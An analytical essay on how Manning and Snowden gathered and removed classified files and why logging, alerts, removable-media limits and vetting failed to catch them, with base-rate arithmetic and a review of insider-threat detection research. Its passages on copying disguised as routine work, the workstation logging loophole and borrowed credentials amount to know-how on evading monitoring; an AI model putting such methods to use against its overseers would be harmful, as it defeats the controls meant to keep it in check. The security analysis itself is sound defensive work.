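Soldiers also ran programs they had no authority to install. Milliman was the only person at the base with administrator rights on the analysts' laptops. He sent requests for new software to his civilian superiors, who took a couple of days to answer. Some soldiers put programs on their desktops instead, and he told them to stop. The laptops could have blocked this, but nobody had set them up to do so. Milliman agreed with the defence that this was because he worked for the soldiers.

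Manning had installed a chat program called mIRC for several colleagues, and officers considered it essential. The comparison with Wget is imperfect because Cherepko and Milliman both believed that the Army had authorised mIRC, but neither thought it had authorised Wget. Shaver accepted that Wget is a data-mining tool and that analysts mine data as part of their job. He had not examined the other computers in the SCIF, so he could not say whether anyone else used it. The defence therefore showed that unapproved software was common, but did not show that Wget was in common use.

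Cherepko testified that the brigade could not find Manning's signed copy of the rules for using the network. The brigade kept the signed copies of more than 2,000 users in paper folders, and it had also lost Cherepko's.

The lax culture is a fair defence for installing WinRAR on a work laptop, and perhaps Wget, but not for what Manning did after taking a disc out of the room. She admitted to Lind that she had no authority to remove any of the files named in the charges from the SCIF, copy them to her own computer or send them to WikiLeaks, and that she had known this was illegal.

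A later review found that the helicopter video was not classified, although Manning had checked it against a table of classification rules and believed that it was. She also explained that soldiers needed someone more senior to check a disc before they took even unclassified material off SIPRNet. Practice varied, and some people thought it was enough to mark the disc "unclassified" themselves, but Manning had not asked anyone to check hers.

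For the war reports, the clear violation came on 8 January, when Manning left the SCIF with the disc in her pocket. With the cables, it came earlier in the process, when she began copying the whole collection. She had already sent WikiLeaks several batches of files by then, so her purpose in copying was improper.

### Adrian Lamo and the arrest

The Army identified Manning because she told Adrian Lamo, an American former hacker, about the leak. She had never met Lamo but began chatting with him online in May 2010, after losing her job in the SCIF. He reported her to the authorities, and the Army arrested her that month.

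Manning also told a man named Eric Schmiedl, not just Lamo. In e-mails from the same month, which Johnson recovered, she asked Schmiedl whether he was familiar with WikiLeaks and then wrote that she was the source of the helicopter video.

Johnson was instructed to search her laptop for classified information and for the chats with Lamo. He found the chats in her messaging program, under the username "bradass87", so prosecutors did not have to rely on Lamo's copy alone. Manning had used the same name for her account with the Open Source Center, an intelligence service that collects published material, where she had searched for "Iceland" and "WikiLeaks" about 30 times each. Madaras testified that he had never searched for either on the computers they shared.

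Shaver's unit later requested the Centaur network data for the addresses of Manning's two work laptops, covering October 2009 to the end of May 2010. It did not look at the traffic of any other computer on SIPRNet.

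## How Snowden collected documents at NSA Hawaii

Manning had to put Wget on her work laptop herself. When Snowden started copying files two years later, the program was already available on the NSA's classified networks because systems administrators used it routinely. The House Intelligence Committee concluded that none of his methods for gathering files took advanced computer skills.

When Snowden began working for Dell at the NSA's regional centre in Hawaii, most of the staff had just moved to a new building. He and other technical support workers stayed in the Kunia "tunnel", an underground facility from the Second World War originally meant for assembling aircraft. His job included moving large numbers of files between SharePoint servers, which employees used to share documents.

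Snowden gave his own account in his memoir, *Permanent Record*, published in September 2019. *Review of Snowden's book Permanent Record* (2019), a critical article on the Electrospaces blog, goes through it with page references. Snowden described himself as the only employee of the Office of Information Sharing, with duties he could have performed in his sleep. He wrote scripts to do much of the work, which left him time to read. Michigan Public (2019) noted how much access he had for someone of such modest status.

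The committee's account comes largely from the NSA. It relies on a timeline and a paper about Snowden's methods that the agency produced in the autumn of 2014, and on interviews with an NSA lawyer and an NSA security official. The agency used forensic work to reconstruct his methods, but much of the explanation is blacked out in the public version, as The Intercept pointed out. Snowden broadly dismissed the full review as a "parade of falsity" that was "accidentally exonerating", according to Common Dreams' *House Intel Report Accidentally Exonerating, Says Snowden* (2016). His specific objections about the copying are to the starting date and the claim about passwords.

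### Downloading in bulk

Snowden began with Wget and a similar tool called DownThemAll!, both designed to cope with slow or unstable connections. According to the review text that Atkinson reproduced, he sometimes wrote simple scripts to generate lists of web addresses for these tools. For example, if an internal site numbered its pages in order, a script could generate each page's address from its number.

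The committee stresses that neither tool was aimed at material about privacy or civil liberties. Snowden downloaded "all information" from internal NSA networks and from the classified web pages of other intelligence agencies, presumably everything the tools could reach. The official total of 1.5 million documents excludes 374,000 blank ones that he copied from an Army intelligence message system. The blank documents are good evidence that he was collecting automatically, without looking at each file first, since nobody would choose to copy them. They are weaker evidence about his motive, since someone looking for surveillance programmes might also copy everything and sort it later.

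The House Intelligence Committee's declassified report dates the start of the unauthorised downloading to 12 July 2012. (The Electrospaces article incorrectly gives the committee's date as around 1 August.) The date comes from the NSA's timeline, and the logs behind it are not public. Snowden explains the activity as file transfers, and emptywheel notes that at about that time he was also troubleshooting a template connected with Section 702, the legal authority for PRISM. It suggests that the NSA may think he obtained some of his surveillance documents that way.

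The exact day matters less than the committee's broader point that Snowden was collecting documents long before March 2013, when James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, gave the testimony to Congress that Snowden later called his "breaking point". Snowden's memoir supports the committee on this. He wrote that he went to Hawaii determined to find out whether a system of mass surveillance existed, and that his search "began not with the copying of documents, but with the reading of them". He had also contacted Greenwald by December 2012.

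At first Snowden saved what he gathered on his personal network drive, his storage space on a shared server. In 2012 another administrator noticed that the drive was using far more space than most and asked him what he was doing. Snowden replied that he was downloading system patches, which fix faults in software. The answer was believable because this was one of his duties. The committee heard this story from the NSA lawyer, not from the administrator, so the exact words may have changed.

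### Heartbeat

Snowden's memoir also describes a complaint about storage, but says that he then decided to share his saved files with colleagues. By his account, he had been saving whatever interested him from "readboards", digital bulletin boards where each NSA site posted news, and someone complained that he had exceeded his quota. Sharing the collection gave him a reason to gather material from more and more sources, and he called it "the perfect cover".

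Snowden wrote that he then got his boss's approval for an automated readboard that would constantly look for new documents. It searched NSANet, JWICS and the networks of the CIA and the FBI. Ordinary news readers collect headlines and links, but Snowden's system copied whole documents. The official reason was that NSA Hawaii would still have the information it needed if a power cut or cyberattack severed its fibre-optic link to headquarters. He named the system Heartbeat and said it supplied nearly all the documents he later gave to journalists.

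If this is right, much of what looks like theft in the committee's account began as an approved project, at least formally. Heartbeat fits some of the official findings. The committee says the documents came from NSANet and JWICS, both of which Heartbeat searched, and that Snowden used automatic downloading tools. In a video appearance in August 2019, he acknowledged that he "wrote some scrapers", which are tools of this kind.

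No public document confirms his boss's approval. Two passages after the committee's description of the scraping are blacked out, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee knew about Heartbeat or considered it authorised. It is also unclear whether the memoir and the review describe the same complaint about storage. If they do, Snowden gave his colleague a false or incomplete answer about patches and later found a better excuse. But he was storing so much that there may easily have been two complaints.

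Even if Heartbeat was fully approved, it would leave much of the collection unexplained. Snowden's claim covers only the documents he gave to journalists. By August 2016 the press had published or referred to fewer than 1,500 documents, less than 0.1 per cent of the 1.5 million. He gave journalists more than they published, but his claim does not explain where he got the documents he did not give them. His boss's permission to copy files for colleagues in Hawaii also did not allow him to take them out of the building.

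Snowden made one of his most important finds during another routine task. In an October 2019 podcast interview, he said he had been helping the team at the next desks by running "dirty word searches", which look for terms that should not appear on a particular system so that administrators can remove misplaced secrets. One search turned up a draft of a highly classified report on STELLARWIND, the warrantless surveillance programme that President George W. Bush authorised after the September 11 attacks. Someone from the NSA inspector general's office had left it on a less secure system. Snowden was supposed to delete the draft, but he read all of it.

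### Colleagues' drives and the hiring test

After the bulk downloading, the committee says, Snowden used his administrator's privileges to search other employees' network drives and copy what interested him. The number of drives he searched is blacked out. In the summary, the committee accuses him of infringing the privacy of "thousands" of government employees and contractors, but this seems to refer to people whose personal details were in the files he removed, not to the number of drives.

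Some of the drives belonged to people deciding whether to hire him, and he searched these for personnel files and files about hiring and promotion. The committee cites a March 2016 NSA document prepared to answer questions about the drives, which is better evidence than a colleague's recollection. These searches are hard to explain as research into surveillance, and the Electrospaces article criticizes the memoir for omitting them.

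In September 2012, Snowden took a test for a job in Tailored Access Operations, the NSA unit that breaks into foreign computer networks. The committee also claims that he had found the test and its answers among the documents he had already taken, and that he used them to pass. The unit offered him about $70,000 a year. He thought he deserved a grade that paid nearly $120,000, and he did not take the job.

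Gellman disputed the story about the test in his article for The Century Foundation, written when only the summary was public. He thought the accusation came from an unsupported statement by Mike McConnell, the vice chairman of Booz Allen. He also pointed out that the military routinely gives the exam to new recruits, so it was hard to see why Snowden, a certified Microsoft engineer with years of experience, would need to steal the answers.

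The full review cites a different source, a 2014 *Vanity Fair* interview with Rick Ledgett, the NSA's deputy director. Ledgett was in a better position to know than McConnell, but a magazine quotation is weak evidence for an official finding, especially when the committee could have asked the NSA for its records. The accusation is unproven but still plausible despite Gellman's argument, because people who could pass an exam honestly sometimes cheat anyway. Gellman himself admitted that he did not know for sure.

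### The credentials dispute

As an administrator, Snowden could read files on the servers he maintained, but he could not access other parts of the NSA's network. The agency identified users with digital certificates, part of its public key infrastructure (PKI). Servers check a user's certificate to determine what that user can open, and the user unlocks the certificate with a password. Anyone who has both the certificate and the password can open whatever the holder can, and the server will normally record the holder's name.

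In November 2013 Reuters, citing an anonymous source, reported that Snowden might have persuaded 20 to 25 colleagues in Hawaii to give him their logins and passwords. Snowden denied this in an online question-and-answer session the following January, writing, "I never stole any passwords, nor did I trick an army of co-workers" (ABC News, *Edward Snowden Denies 'Stealing' NSA Co-Workers' Passwords*, 2014).

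The best evidence against Snowden is *Congressional Notification* (Bauman, 2014), an NSA memorandum to the House Judiciary Committee dated 10 February 2014. Ethan Bauman, the NSA's director of legislative affairs, wrote that a civilian NSA employee had made several admissions to the FBI on 18 June 2013. The employee admitted that he had let Snowden use his certificate to reach classified information on NSANet, although he knew that Snowden did not have permission to see it. He also admitted that he had typed his password at Snowden's computer at Snowden's request. According to Bauman, Snowden captured the password without the employee's knowledge and used it to get still more access.

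The NSA revoked the employee's clearance that November, and he resigned on 10 January 2014. Bauman added that the agency had barred a member of the military and a contractor from its premises and information in August 2013. He did not explain what either had done, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Three former NSA workers accused of aiding Snowden* (2014).

The admission about the certificate is strong evidence. It came within two weeks of the first newspaper story and was likely to lose the employee his job. He had a reason to claim ignorance of Snowden's plans, but no obvious reason to invent the sharing. The claim about the password is harder to assess. If Snowden captured it secretly, the employee could not have seen it happen. The NSA must then have learned of it another way, perhaps from its forensic work, but Bauman did not say how.

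Snowden could truthfully deny tricking "an army" even if he had borrowed one colleague's certificate. But if Bauman is right about the password, the first half of Snowden's denial is false.

Two years later the House committee wrote that Snowden had asked "several" colleagues for their credentials. It cited a July 2013 NSA briefing for this claim and Bauman's memorandum for the colleague who resigned. The Electrospaces article treats the committee's review as confirmation of the Reuters story, but "several" does not confirm the story's figure of 20 to 25. The public evidence establishes one case in some detail and suggests there may have been a few more. According to Electrospaces, Snowden does not mention the accusation in his memoir.

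It is unclear how much the borrowed access contributed to the collection. According to MPR News' *NSA* (2014), the memorandum did not reveal how much Snowden had gathered before he used the password. The report also says the NSA denied him access to the network itself, which is probably a misreading, since he worked on NSANet every day. He lacked permission to see particular information on it.

### Why the mixed workstation mattered

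To get the files from the network drive out of the NSA, Snowden used an unusual kind of desktop computer.

An ordinary desktop is a "thick client", with its own processor, memory and hard drive, so it can run programs and store files by itself. A "thin client" is little more than a screen, a keyboard and a connection to a server elsewhere, which does the computing and stores the files. The user still sees what looks like a normal desktop. Thin clients make security easier because administrators can apply the same rules to every user from one place, and no secret files are stored on a hard drive at anyone's desk.

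In 2012, NSA Hawaii was moving from thick clients to thin ones. But it had recently bought many ordinary desktops, and new thin clients would have been an additional expense. So it used a mixture called "thin-on-thick", in which a physical desktop computer was used only to run a virtual one. This gave the agency uniform security policies and easier information sharing without discarding its new machines, but each user still had physical access to a complete computer.

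Snowden asked for one of these machines in late August 2012 and needed no special approval because they were common in the building. According to the committee, he knew that the NSA logged everything users did on thick clients while they were connected to the network, and that the auditing controls would alert security staff if he tried to take data off the network. The committee calls the mixed setup a "loophole" and found no evidence that the NSA had been aware of the weakness.

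The review's explanation of how he used the loophole is blacked out. The unredacted parts show only that he needed the machine to get the files out and that he took them out on removable media. The footnotes refer to an NSA paper about the purpose of a working CD drive and USB port. Emptywheel regards the working drive and port, along with Snowden's ability to download files without a second person present, as glaring security failures. On Manning's laptops, the Army had disabled the USB ports but left the disc burner.

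Snowden's memoir gives a broadly similar account of how he removed the files. According to Shortform's summary of the book, *Permanent Record*, he switched to the night shift and invented a project to test whether files were compatible with older computers. This gave him an excuse to move Heartbeat files onto machines that were not connected to the main networks. He compressed and encrypted them there, put them on small memory cards and smuggled the cards out.

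Both accounts involve physical computers, removable media and a plausible work reason for handling the files. The "older computers" may have been the mixed workstations, but the redactions make that impossible to check. Snowden is the only source for the details of the smuggling.

### The move to Booz Allen Hamilton

Snowden joined Booz Allen Hamilton in late March 2013 and worked for the NSA's threat operations centre. He studied foreign networks and hackers to help defend American military systems against countries including Russia and China. The analyst's job gave him access to additional documents, many of which he later took.

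His new desk did not have a thin-on-thick workstation, so he had to go back after hours to his old desk, in a different NSA building twenty minutes' drive away. The NSA told the committee in writing that his new job never required him to visit the old building, so he had no reason to go there except to remove documents. Emptywheel, who usually objects to the review, accepted this part and said it answered a question she had.

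These visits are the clearest sign in the official account that Snowden was no longer mixing unauthorised copying with legitimate duties. At Dell he could explain large transfers as part of his work, but he had no such explanation for driving to another building at night, as an analyst, to use his former computer. Evidently he still had access to the building and the machine after he changed jobs.

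### About 4,900 documents a day

The House Intelligence Committee estimates that Snowden took 1.5 million documents. Over the 307 days between 12 July 2012 and 15 May 2013, the day he asked for leave, that averages about 4,900 a day, or between three and four a minute if a program ran continuously. Saving that many by hand, at ten seconds each, would have taken more than thirteen hours every day.

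The average rises if the blank documents are included, or if Snowden began removing documents only once he had his mixed workstation. For the second case, the table uses 31 August as the starting date, because the committee says only that he asked for the machine in late August.

| What is counted | Documents | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee's estimate, from 12 July | 1,500,000 | 307 | 4,900 |
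| The same, with blank documents | 1,874,000 | 307 | 6,100 |
| Committee's estimate, from 31 August | 1,500,000 | 257 | 5,800 |
| Manning's diplomatic cables | 251,287 | 13 | 19,300 |

Manning copied the cables at about four times Snowden's average rate, but only for 13 days. Snowden's total was larger because he collected documents for ten months. His actual rate must have varied a lot, since scraping tools can collect thousands of files in an hour and then sit idle for weeks. Documents also differ in size, so the averages are a poor measure of how much data he moved.

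The total is uncertain. Gellman quotes Michael Flynn, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, as saying "we assume that he took" everything he could reach. Keith Alexander, then director of the NSA, said the agency could count only what Snowden had touched and might have downloaded. Even if the total were a tenth of the estimate, Snowden would have taken an average of almost 500 documents a day for ten months, far more than he could have read.

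### Leaving for Hong Kong

On 15 May 2013 Snowden told his supervisor at Booz Allen that he needed two weeks of unpaid leave for medical treatment on the American mainland. He had previously told the supervisor that he had epilepsy. The committee notes that he never produced a doctor's diagnosis, but according to Electrospaces he had received one before taking several months' leave from Dell in 2011, and the memoir gives his health as a reason for moving to Hawaii. The reason he gave for the 2013 leave was false whether or not he had epilepsy. Gellman, who rejected most of the committee's examples of Snowden's dishonesty, accepted this one.

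Snowden flew to Hong Kong four days later, according to the committee's dates. He did not tell his girlfriend where he was going, or his mother, who was visiting him in Hawaii. The committee found no conclusive evidence of why he chose the city, though later accounts say he expected its tradition of free speech to protect him.

Snowden's leave ended on Friday 31 May. Booz Allen started looking for him the following Monday and reported him to the NSA's Office of Security on Wednesday 5 June. The *Guardian* published its first story the same day.

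## Why the copying raised no alarm

No security system uncovered either leak. The Army learned about Manning from Lamo, and Booz Allen started looking for Snowden because he had not returned from leave. At the March 2011 hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, Collins said she was baffled that nobody had noticed Manning's downloads, when her credit card company could spot an unusual charge almost instantly. A 2007 law that she and Lieberman had written already required intelligence agencies to install some auditing on their systems.

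Both networks had controls, and the table compares six kinds. Most of the entries for Snowden come from the House review, so its redactions leave gaps in the table.

| Control | Case | What existed | What it recorded | Why it did not stop the copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Manning | Centaur traffic data and a firewall log | Data volumes and connections to the State Department's server | Investigators requested the Centaur data only afterwards |
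| Logging | Snowden | Logs of everything users did on ordinary desktops connected to the network | Users' actions | The mixed workstation gave him a loophole |
| Alerting | Manning | No monitoring software in the war zone | Nothing | There was no alert to send |
| Alerting | Snowden | Alerts for abnormal traffic and for taking data off the network | No alert for his bulk transfers | Large transfers were part of his job, and the loophole covered the removal |
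| Removable media | Manning | Disabled USB ports, but a working disc burner | The date and time of each disc, on the laptop itself | The brigade needed discs for its work |
| Removable media | Snowden | Apparently a working CD drive and USB port | Not public | He could copy files without a second person |
| Software restrictions | Manning | A written ban on unauthorised programs | Traces on her laptops | Nobody had set the laptops to block them |
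| Software restrictions | Snowden | Scraping tools available to administrators | Not public | He was an administrator |
| Oversight of privileged accounts | Manning | Not relevant, as she had an ordinary account | Nothing | She needed no special privileges |
| Oversight of privileged accounts | Snowden | No two-person control; a colleague noticed his full network drive | Unusually heavy use of storage | He had a believable explanation |
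| Exit checks | Manning | No system for detecting classified files leaving the SCIF | Nothing | She carried the discs out |
| Exit checks | Snowden | Not public | Not public | By his own account, he smuggled out small memory cards |

### Logs without alerts

An audit log only records what happened. For it to trigger an alert, someone has to decide which entries are suspicious, and software has to look for them while the copying is still going on. Someone also has to be responsible for responding to the alert.

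SIPRNet had useful logs. On 9 April 2010 the firewall recorded 95,057 connections from Manning's work laptops to the State Department's server, or more than one a second averaged over the whole day. Opening a single web page can create several connections, but nobody reads cables at that speed. A simple limit on daily connections would probably have caught her. It is unknown how many innocent users it would also have caught, because the investigators did not examine other computers' traffic.

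The Defense Department began installing monitoring software, the Host Based Security System, in 2008. Ferguson told the senators that about 40 per cent of the department's systems in the United States had it when Manning copied the files. None of the systems in the war zone did. He described the computers there as "cobbled together", which made new software harder to install than in a company where every machine is alike. He also acknowledged that the department had concentrated on outside intruders. Those defences had little to detect because Manning did not have to break in.

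The software might not have been enough anyway. Takai and Ferguson said it could block disc drives and report each attempt to write to a disc as it happened. A separate module, developed by the NSA, was supposed to find questionable behaviour in the audit logs, but the department was still testing it in March 2011. In Iraq in 2010, the software could therefore have reported Manning's discs, along with every disc other soldiers burned for work, but it would probably have missed the downloading.

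It is also unclear who would have responded. The department's studies after the leak found that it needed to define more clearly who was responsible for detecting and dealing with insiders. In Manning's brigade, Cherepko had told his supervisor and the executive officer about widespread rule-breaking on SIPRNet. He knew of no action that followed, the Mail & Guardian reported. Silicon UK's *Army's Lax Security Highlighted In US WikiLeaks Hearing* quotes Fulton as saying there were too few supervisors to watch everyone "every second of the day".

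### Copying that looked like work

The NSA had logs and also alerts for abnormal traffic, but Snowden's bulk downloads did not set off the alerts. According to the review text that Atkinson reproduced, this was because his job involved moving large amounts of data between servers. Such software generally compares activity with what is normal for a user or a job, so if an administrator often moves thousands of files, another thousand look normal. The committee notes that Snowden was authorised to make large transfers within the network, but not to take data off it to leak it. While the data is still inside the network, a transfer made to prepare a leak looks much the same as a routine one.

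A rule that considered where the files were going might have worked better. Moving files between shared servers was part of Snowden's job, but filling his personal network drive was harder to explain. His fellow administrator noticed this and asked Snowden, who said the files were system patches. The public part of the review mentions no further check, although looking at the files would have shown whether that was true.

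Collins's comparison with credit card companies also fails here. A card company can ask the cardholder about a strange charge, and the cardholder usually wants to stop the fraud. In an insider case, the account holder may be the culprit, so someone else has to confirm the explanation.

Manning's copying of the war reports also resembled her work, since exporting records from CIDNE was part of her job. Copying the Afghan reports was a stronger warning sign, but CIDNE did not record who read them. Her use of Wget to copy the cables did not resemble her work. O'Brien records that Showman, who worked in the same section, did not know what Wget was and had never needed it for the job. At trial, prosecutors stressed that the program was unauthorised and that many of Manning's searches were unrelated to her work.

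Even a colleague's suspicion of Manning raised no alarm. Madaras told Milliman, who repaired the laptops, that he thought Manning had "done" something to the computer they shared and was "always messing with them". Milliman assumed the hard drive needed routine maintenance, according to *Witness*, a set of notes on his testimony. This was a reasonable guess because the laptops crashed often, and there is no sign that Madaras suspected a leak.

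Discs leaving the SCIF would not have looked odd either, since soldiers brought in their own music. Manning's roommate, Eric Baker, testified that nobody had told him he could not keep CDs in their quarters. A guard inspecting discs at the door would have needed a computer to tell music from combat reports.

### False alarms when leakers are rare

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one of a network's 100,000 users is a leaker, and that a very good detector catches 99 per cent of leakers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else.

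It will probably flag the leaker, but it will also flag about 1,000 innocent people. The chance that any one flagged person is the leaker is the expected number of correct alarms divided by the expected number of all alarms:

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 999.99) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.

Catching every leaker instead of 99 per cent would barely change the result. For a flagged person to have an even chance of being the leaker, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 100,000. If it made a new judgement every day with the same error rate, security staff would have 1,000 false alarms a day.

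Reducing the number of people who can copy in bulk helps much more. If only 1,000 people can, and the leaker is one of them, the detector flags about ten innocent people, and the chance that a flagged person is the leaker rises to about 9 per cent. If the leaker is not among the 1,000, the restriction itself prevents the bulk copying.

A second check with the same error rates has almost the same effect, provided that its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first.

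| People who can copy in bulk | Checks that must both or singly flag a person | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is the leaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | One | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | One | 10 | 9% |
| 100,000 | Two, with unrelated errors | 10 | 9% |
| 1,000 | Two, with unrelated errors | 0.1 | 91% |

In practice, it is hard to find two checks whose errors are unrelated. An administrator who downloads patches produces both heavy network traffic and a full storage drive, so the two should not count as separate pieces of evidence. A better second check would use a different kind of information, such as whether a supervisor had assigned the work.

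The argument about false alarms is strongest for vague signs, such as larger transfers than usual. It is a weaker excuse in Manning's case, because few analysts were likely to connect to one server 95,057 times in a day. A rule flagging that many connections could have had a false-alarm rate far below 1 per cent.

### How well detection works in research

Researchers seldom have records of real leakers to test their detectors on. *Chimera* (2025), which describes a system for simulating insiders, explains that collecting and labelling an organisation's real logs can be prohibitively expensive. The public datasets are generally artificial, including the behaviour of the innocent employees, and a detector's false-alarm rate depends on that behaviour. A simulated office may not include analysts with failing laptops, pirated films and legitimate reasons to burn discs.

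The standard test for insider-threat detectors is the CERT Insider Threat Dataset, a collection of invented records of e-mails, logins, web visits, file access and device use. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), which proposes a replacement, criticises it for lacking several kinds of attack. One is staging in several phases, in which an insider gathers files in one place before moving them out in steps, as Manning and Snowden both did. A good score on the CERT data is therefore weak evidence that a detector would have caught either of them. The replacement data are more varied but also invented.

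*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) reports one of the larger improvements on the CERT data. (SIEM software combines logs from many systems.) The paper compares a detector based on fixed rules and thresholds with one that also weighs evidence from behaviour, e-mail and the order of events. The second detector raised 6.32 false alarms a day, 92 per cent fewer than the first detector's 79.72.

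That would help security staff, though 6.32 a day is still about 2,300 a year. The paper also describes the CERT data as coming from a real enterprise and treats the result as evidence that the method works outside its own simulation. *Chimera* and *OrgForge-IT* describe the data as synthetic. If they are right, the method was tested on a second simulated organisation, which is much easier than a test in a working office.

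Language models have made test data easier to produce. In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*, Gelman, Hastings and Kenley (2025) used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to write system log messages, 1 per cent of which showed signs of an insider threat, and then compared how well Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o found the suspicious ones. Sonnet did better on nearly every measure and raised fewer false alarms. But Sonnet had also written the messages, so it may have done better because the signs of a threat matched patterns it tends to produce.

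The researchers chose 1 per cent to reflect how rare insider events are, but leaks on this scale are even rarer. If 1 per cent of all messages were genuine, half of the messages flagged by the invented detector above would be genuine. If only one message in 100,000 were genuine, that share would fall to 0.1 per cent.

### Testing the committee's three fixes

The House committee concluded that three fairly simple measures would have "dramatically reduced" the number of files Snowden could remove, or stopped him altogether. The NSA could have automatically detected malicious use of scraping tools such as Wget, physically disabled removable media on the workstations of staff who didn't need it for their work, and required two people for any transfer to removable media.

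Detecting the scraping tools looks the least convincing, because it depends on deciding what counts as "malicious". Administrators were allowed to use Wget, so an alert for every use would have flagged ordinary work. An alert for copying other agencies' websites in bulk would have been more useful. But if Snowden's boss had approved Heartbeat, as Snowden claims, Snowden had an official reason to do that too. He could also write scripts, so a detector that looked only for particular programs might have led him to write his own.

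The same measure would have worked better against Manning's copying of the cables and the Guantanamo files. Wget had no approved use on her laptop, so even a crude alert should have produced few false alarms. It would not have helped with the war reports, which she copied without Wget.

Disabling removable media is more promising. Snowden's after-hours trips back to his old desk show that the choice of hardware constrained him. While he was an administrator at Dell, he could probably have claimed a work reason for an exception. He had no such reason after he changed jobs, and the measure would have stopped him then if the NSA had tied the exception to him personally and cancelled it when he left. But if a working drive had stayed at his old desk for the next administrator, he could still have used it.

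Disabling the USB ports was not enough to stop Manning, because her brigade still needed discs for its work. The Defense Department later disabled disc-writing on most SIPRNet machines but kept it on about 12 per cent, largely in deployed areas like hers. A ban that exempted people who needed discs for work could easily have exempted her whole section. Limiting disc-writing to one shared machine would have been safer.

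Two-person control is the strongest of the three measures. Snowden would have needed another authorised person for each transfer and would have had to answer repeated questions convincingly. But colleagues can be too trusting, like the one who, according to Bauman, let Snowden use his digital certificate. The second person also could not have checked everything. Looking at 1.5 million documents for one second each would take about 417 hours, and inspecting a compressed, encrypted file would not show what was in it. It would have been more useful to ask why anyone needed to move so much.

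On the mixed workstations, a two-person rule enforced only by the virtual desktop might not have covered the physical computer underneath. For the rule to work, the NSA would have had to disable that computer's other drives and ports.

A second person might well have questioned Manning's disc of a quarter of a million cables. The disc of war reports is a harder case. If it began as a backup, as she maintained, a second soldier could have approved it in good faith, and she could still have pocketed it days later. Preventing that would have required controls on the disc after it was made, such as numbering discs, locking them up and checking people at the door, and the committee's three measures include no such controls.

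In Snowden's case, the committee's claim is plausible, assuming the NSA had adopted all three measures and enforced them on every machine. Most of the benefit would have come from the controls on removable media. It is also safer to predict that the measures would have greatly reduced the number of documents he took than that they would have stopped him altogether. Even with 99 per cent fewer documents than the official total, he would have had 15,000, more than ten times as many as the press had published or referred to by August 2016.

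## Warning signs and security vetting before the leaks

The Army and the NSA relied on vetting and supervision as well as technical controls. The government had investigated Manning and Snowden before giving them access, and it expected supervisors to report anyone who later gave cause for concern. Supervisors noticed problems with both of them, but most were ordinary trouble at work, and none pointed clearly to a leak.

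### How clearance investigations worked

An applicant for a security clearance fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, relatives, debts, arrests, drug use and foreign contacts. Investigators compare the answers with police, credit and employment records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and people who know them, and are supposed to find some references the applicant did not name. The CIA and the NSA add a polygraph, in which a machine records pulse, breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions.

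Investigators collect information about the applicant, and an official called an adjudicator decides whether to grant the clearance, using written guidelines on matters such as honesty, money, foreign ties and the handling of secrets. The adjudicator can grant a clearance despite one unfavourable report.

At the time of the leaks, the government was supposed to repeat the background investigation of people with Top Secret clearances about every five years. In between, it relied on clearance holders to report their own problems and on supervisors to report what they saw. An Army commander could file a "derogatory" report and suspend a soldier's access while officials reconsidered the clearance.

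A 1995 presidential order barred adjudicators from drawing a negative conclusion from mental health counselling alone, or refusing access to classified information solely because of someone's sexual orientation.

### Manning at Fort Drum

The first reported warnings about Manning date from the summer of 2009, before her brigade left for Iraq. In *Investigations*, O'Brien (2012) collected the evidence from court papers, hearings and press reports.

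Manning's lawyers told the court that they expected her direct supervisor, Staff Sergeant Kyle Balonek, to describe a conversation with Master Sergeant Paul Adkins, the senior enlisted soldier in the intelligence section. By their account, Balonek told Adkins that Manning's emotional problems made her unsuited to military service. He then raised the matter every month, but knew that Adkins would stop listening if he repeated himself too often.

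Balonek never gave this testimony. He invoked his right not to incriminate himself, and prosecutors declined to grant him immunity. The dates in the lawyers' summary are also inconsistent, since it says he arrived in May 2009, observed the section for about 90 days, and then spoke to Adkins in June or July.

The news service McClatchy reported a similar warning, citing military investigators' findings. Manning's direct supervisor had advised against sending her to Iraq and had said that she threw chairs at colleagues and shouted at soldiers who outranked her. O'Brien identifies this supervisor as Balonek, so the two accounts may come from the same person.

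Supervisors referred Manning for therapy in August 2009, after one of them found her screaming. An unnamed official told the *Washington Post* that a mental health specialist had also recommended leaving her behind when her unit deployed to Iraq.

The brigade took Manning to Iraq anyway. According to McClatchy's sources, it was short of intelligence analysts, and commanders hoped to deal with her disciplinary problems there. Each commander then assumed that someone else was doing so. The shortage was a real reason to take her, but it also gave commanders a reason to put off a decision that would have left them with one fewer analyst.

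### Outbursts in Iraq

At Manning's sentencing hearing in August 2013, the court heard testimony about how her superiors had handled her after she arrived. Chief Warrant Officer Joshua Ehresman described an outburst in December 2009, when another soldier was speaking to Manning about being late. She slammed her fist on a table and then overturned it, dumping the computers onto the floor (The Washington Times, 2013).

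On 24 April 2010 Manning e-mailed Adkins about her gender and attached a photograph of herself in a wig and makeup. Adkins did not tell his superiors. On 26 April he wrote a memorandum for the record saying that she stopped in mid-sentence and stared blankly when people spoke to her, and that this was getting worse. He did not send the memorandum to a superior.

In May a supervisor found Manning curled into a ball. The same day she hit another soldier, a woman, in the face, and she lost her place in the SCIF as a result. Balonek was also expected to describe finding Manning curled up and rocking in the brigade's conference room, which may have been a separate incident.

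| Date | What superiors saw or heard | What they did | What WikiLeaks had by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2009 | Outbursts, and advice not to deploy her | Referred her for therapy, then deployed her | Nothing |
| December 2009 | The overturned table | Kept her working as an analyst | Nothing |
| 24 April 2010 | Her e-mail about her gender | Adkins kept it to himself | The war reports, the helicopter video, the Guantanamo files and the main set of cables |
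| 26 April 2010 | Blank stares and broken-off sentences | Adkins wrote a memorandum for the record | The same |
| 8 May 2010 | The punch | Removed her from the SCIF | The same |

Manning's most alarming behaviour therefore came too late for a response to prevent the leak. If Adkins had sent his memorandum up the chain and the Army had suspended her access that day, it would have stopped only the second batch of cables, which she copied on 3 May and which became corrupted anyway. The Army would have had to act by about the end of 2009, when it knew of several outbursts and at least one supervisor's advice.

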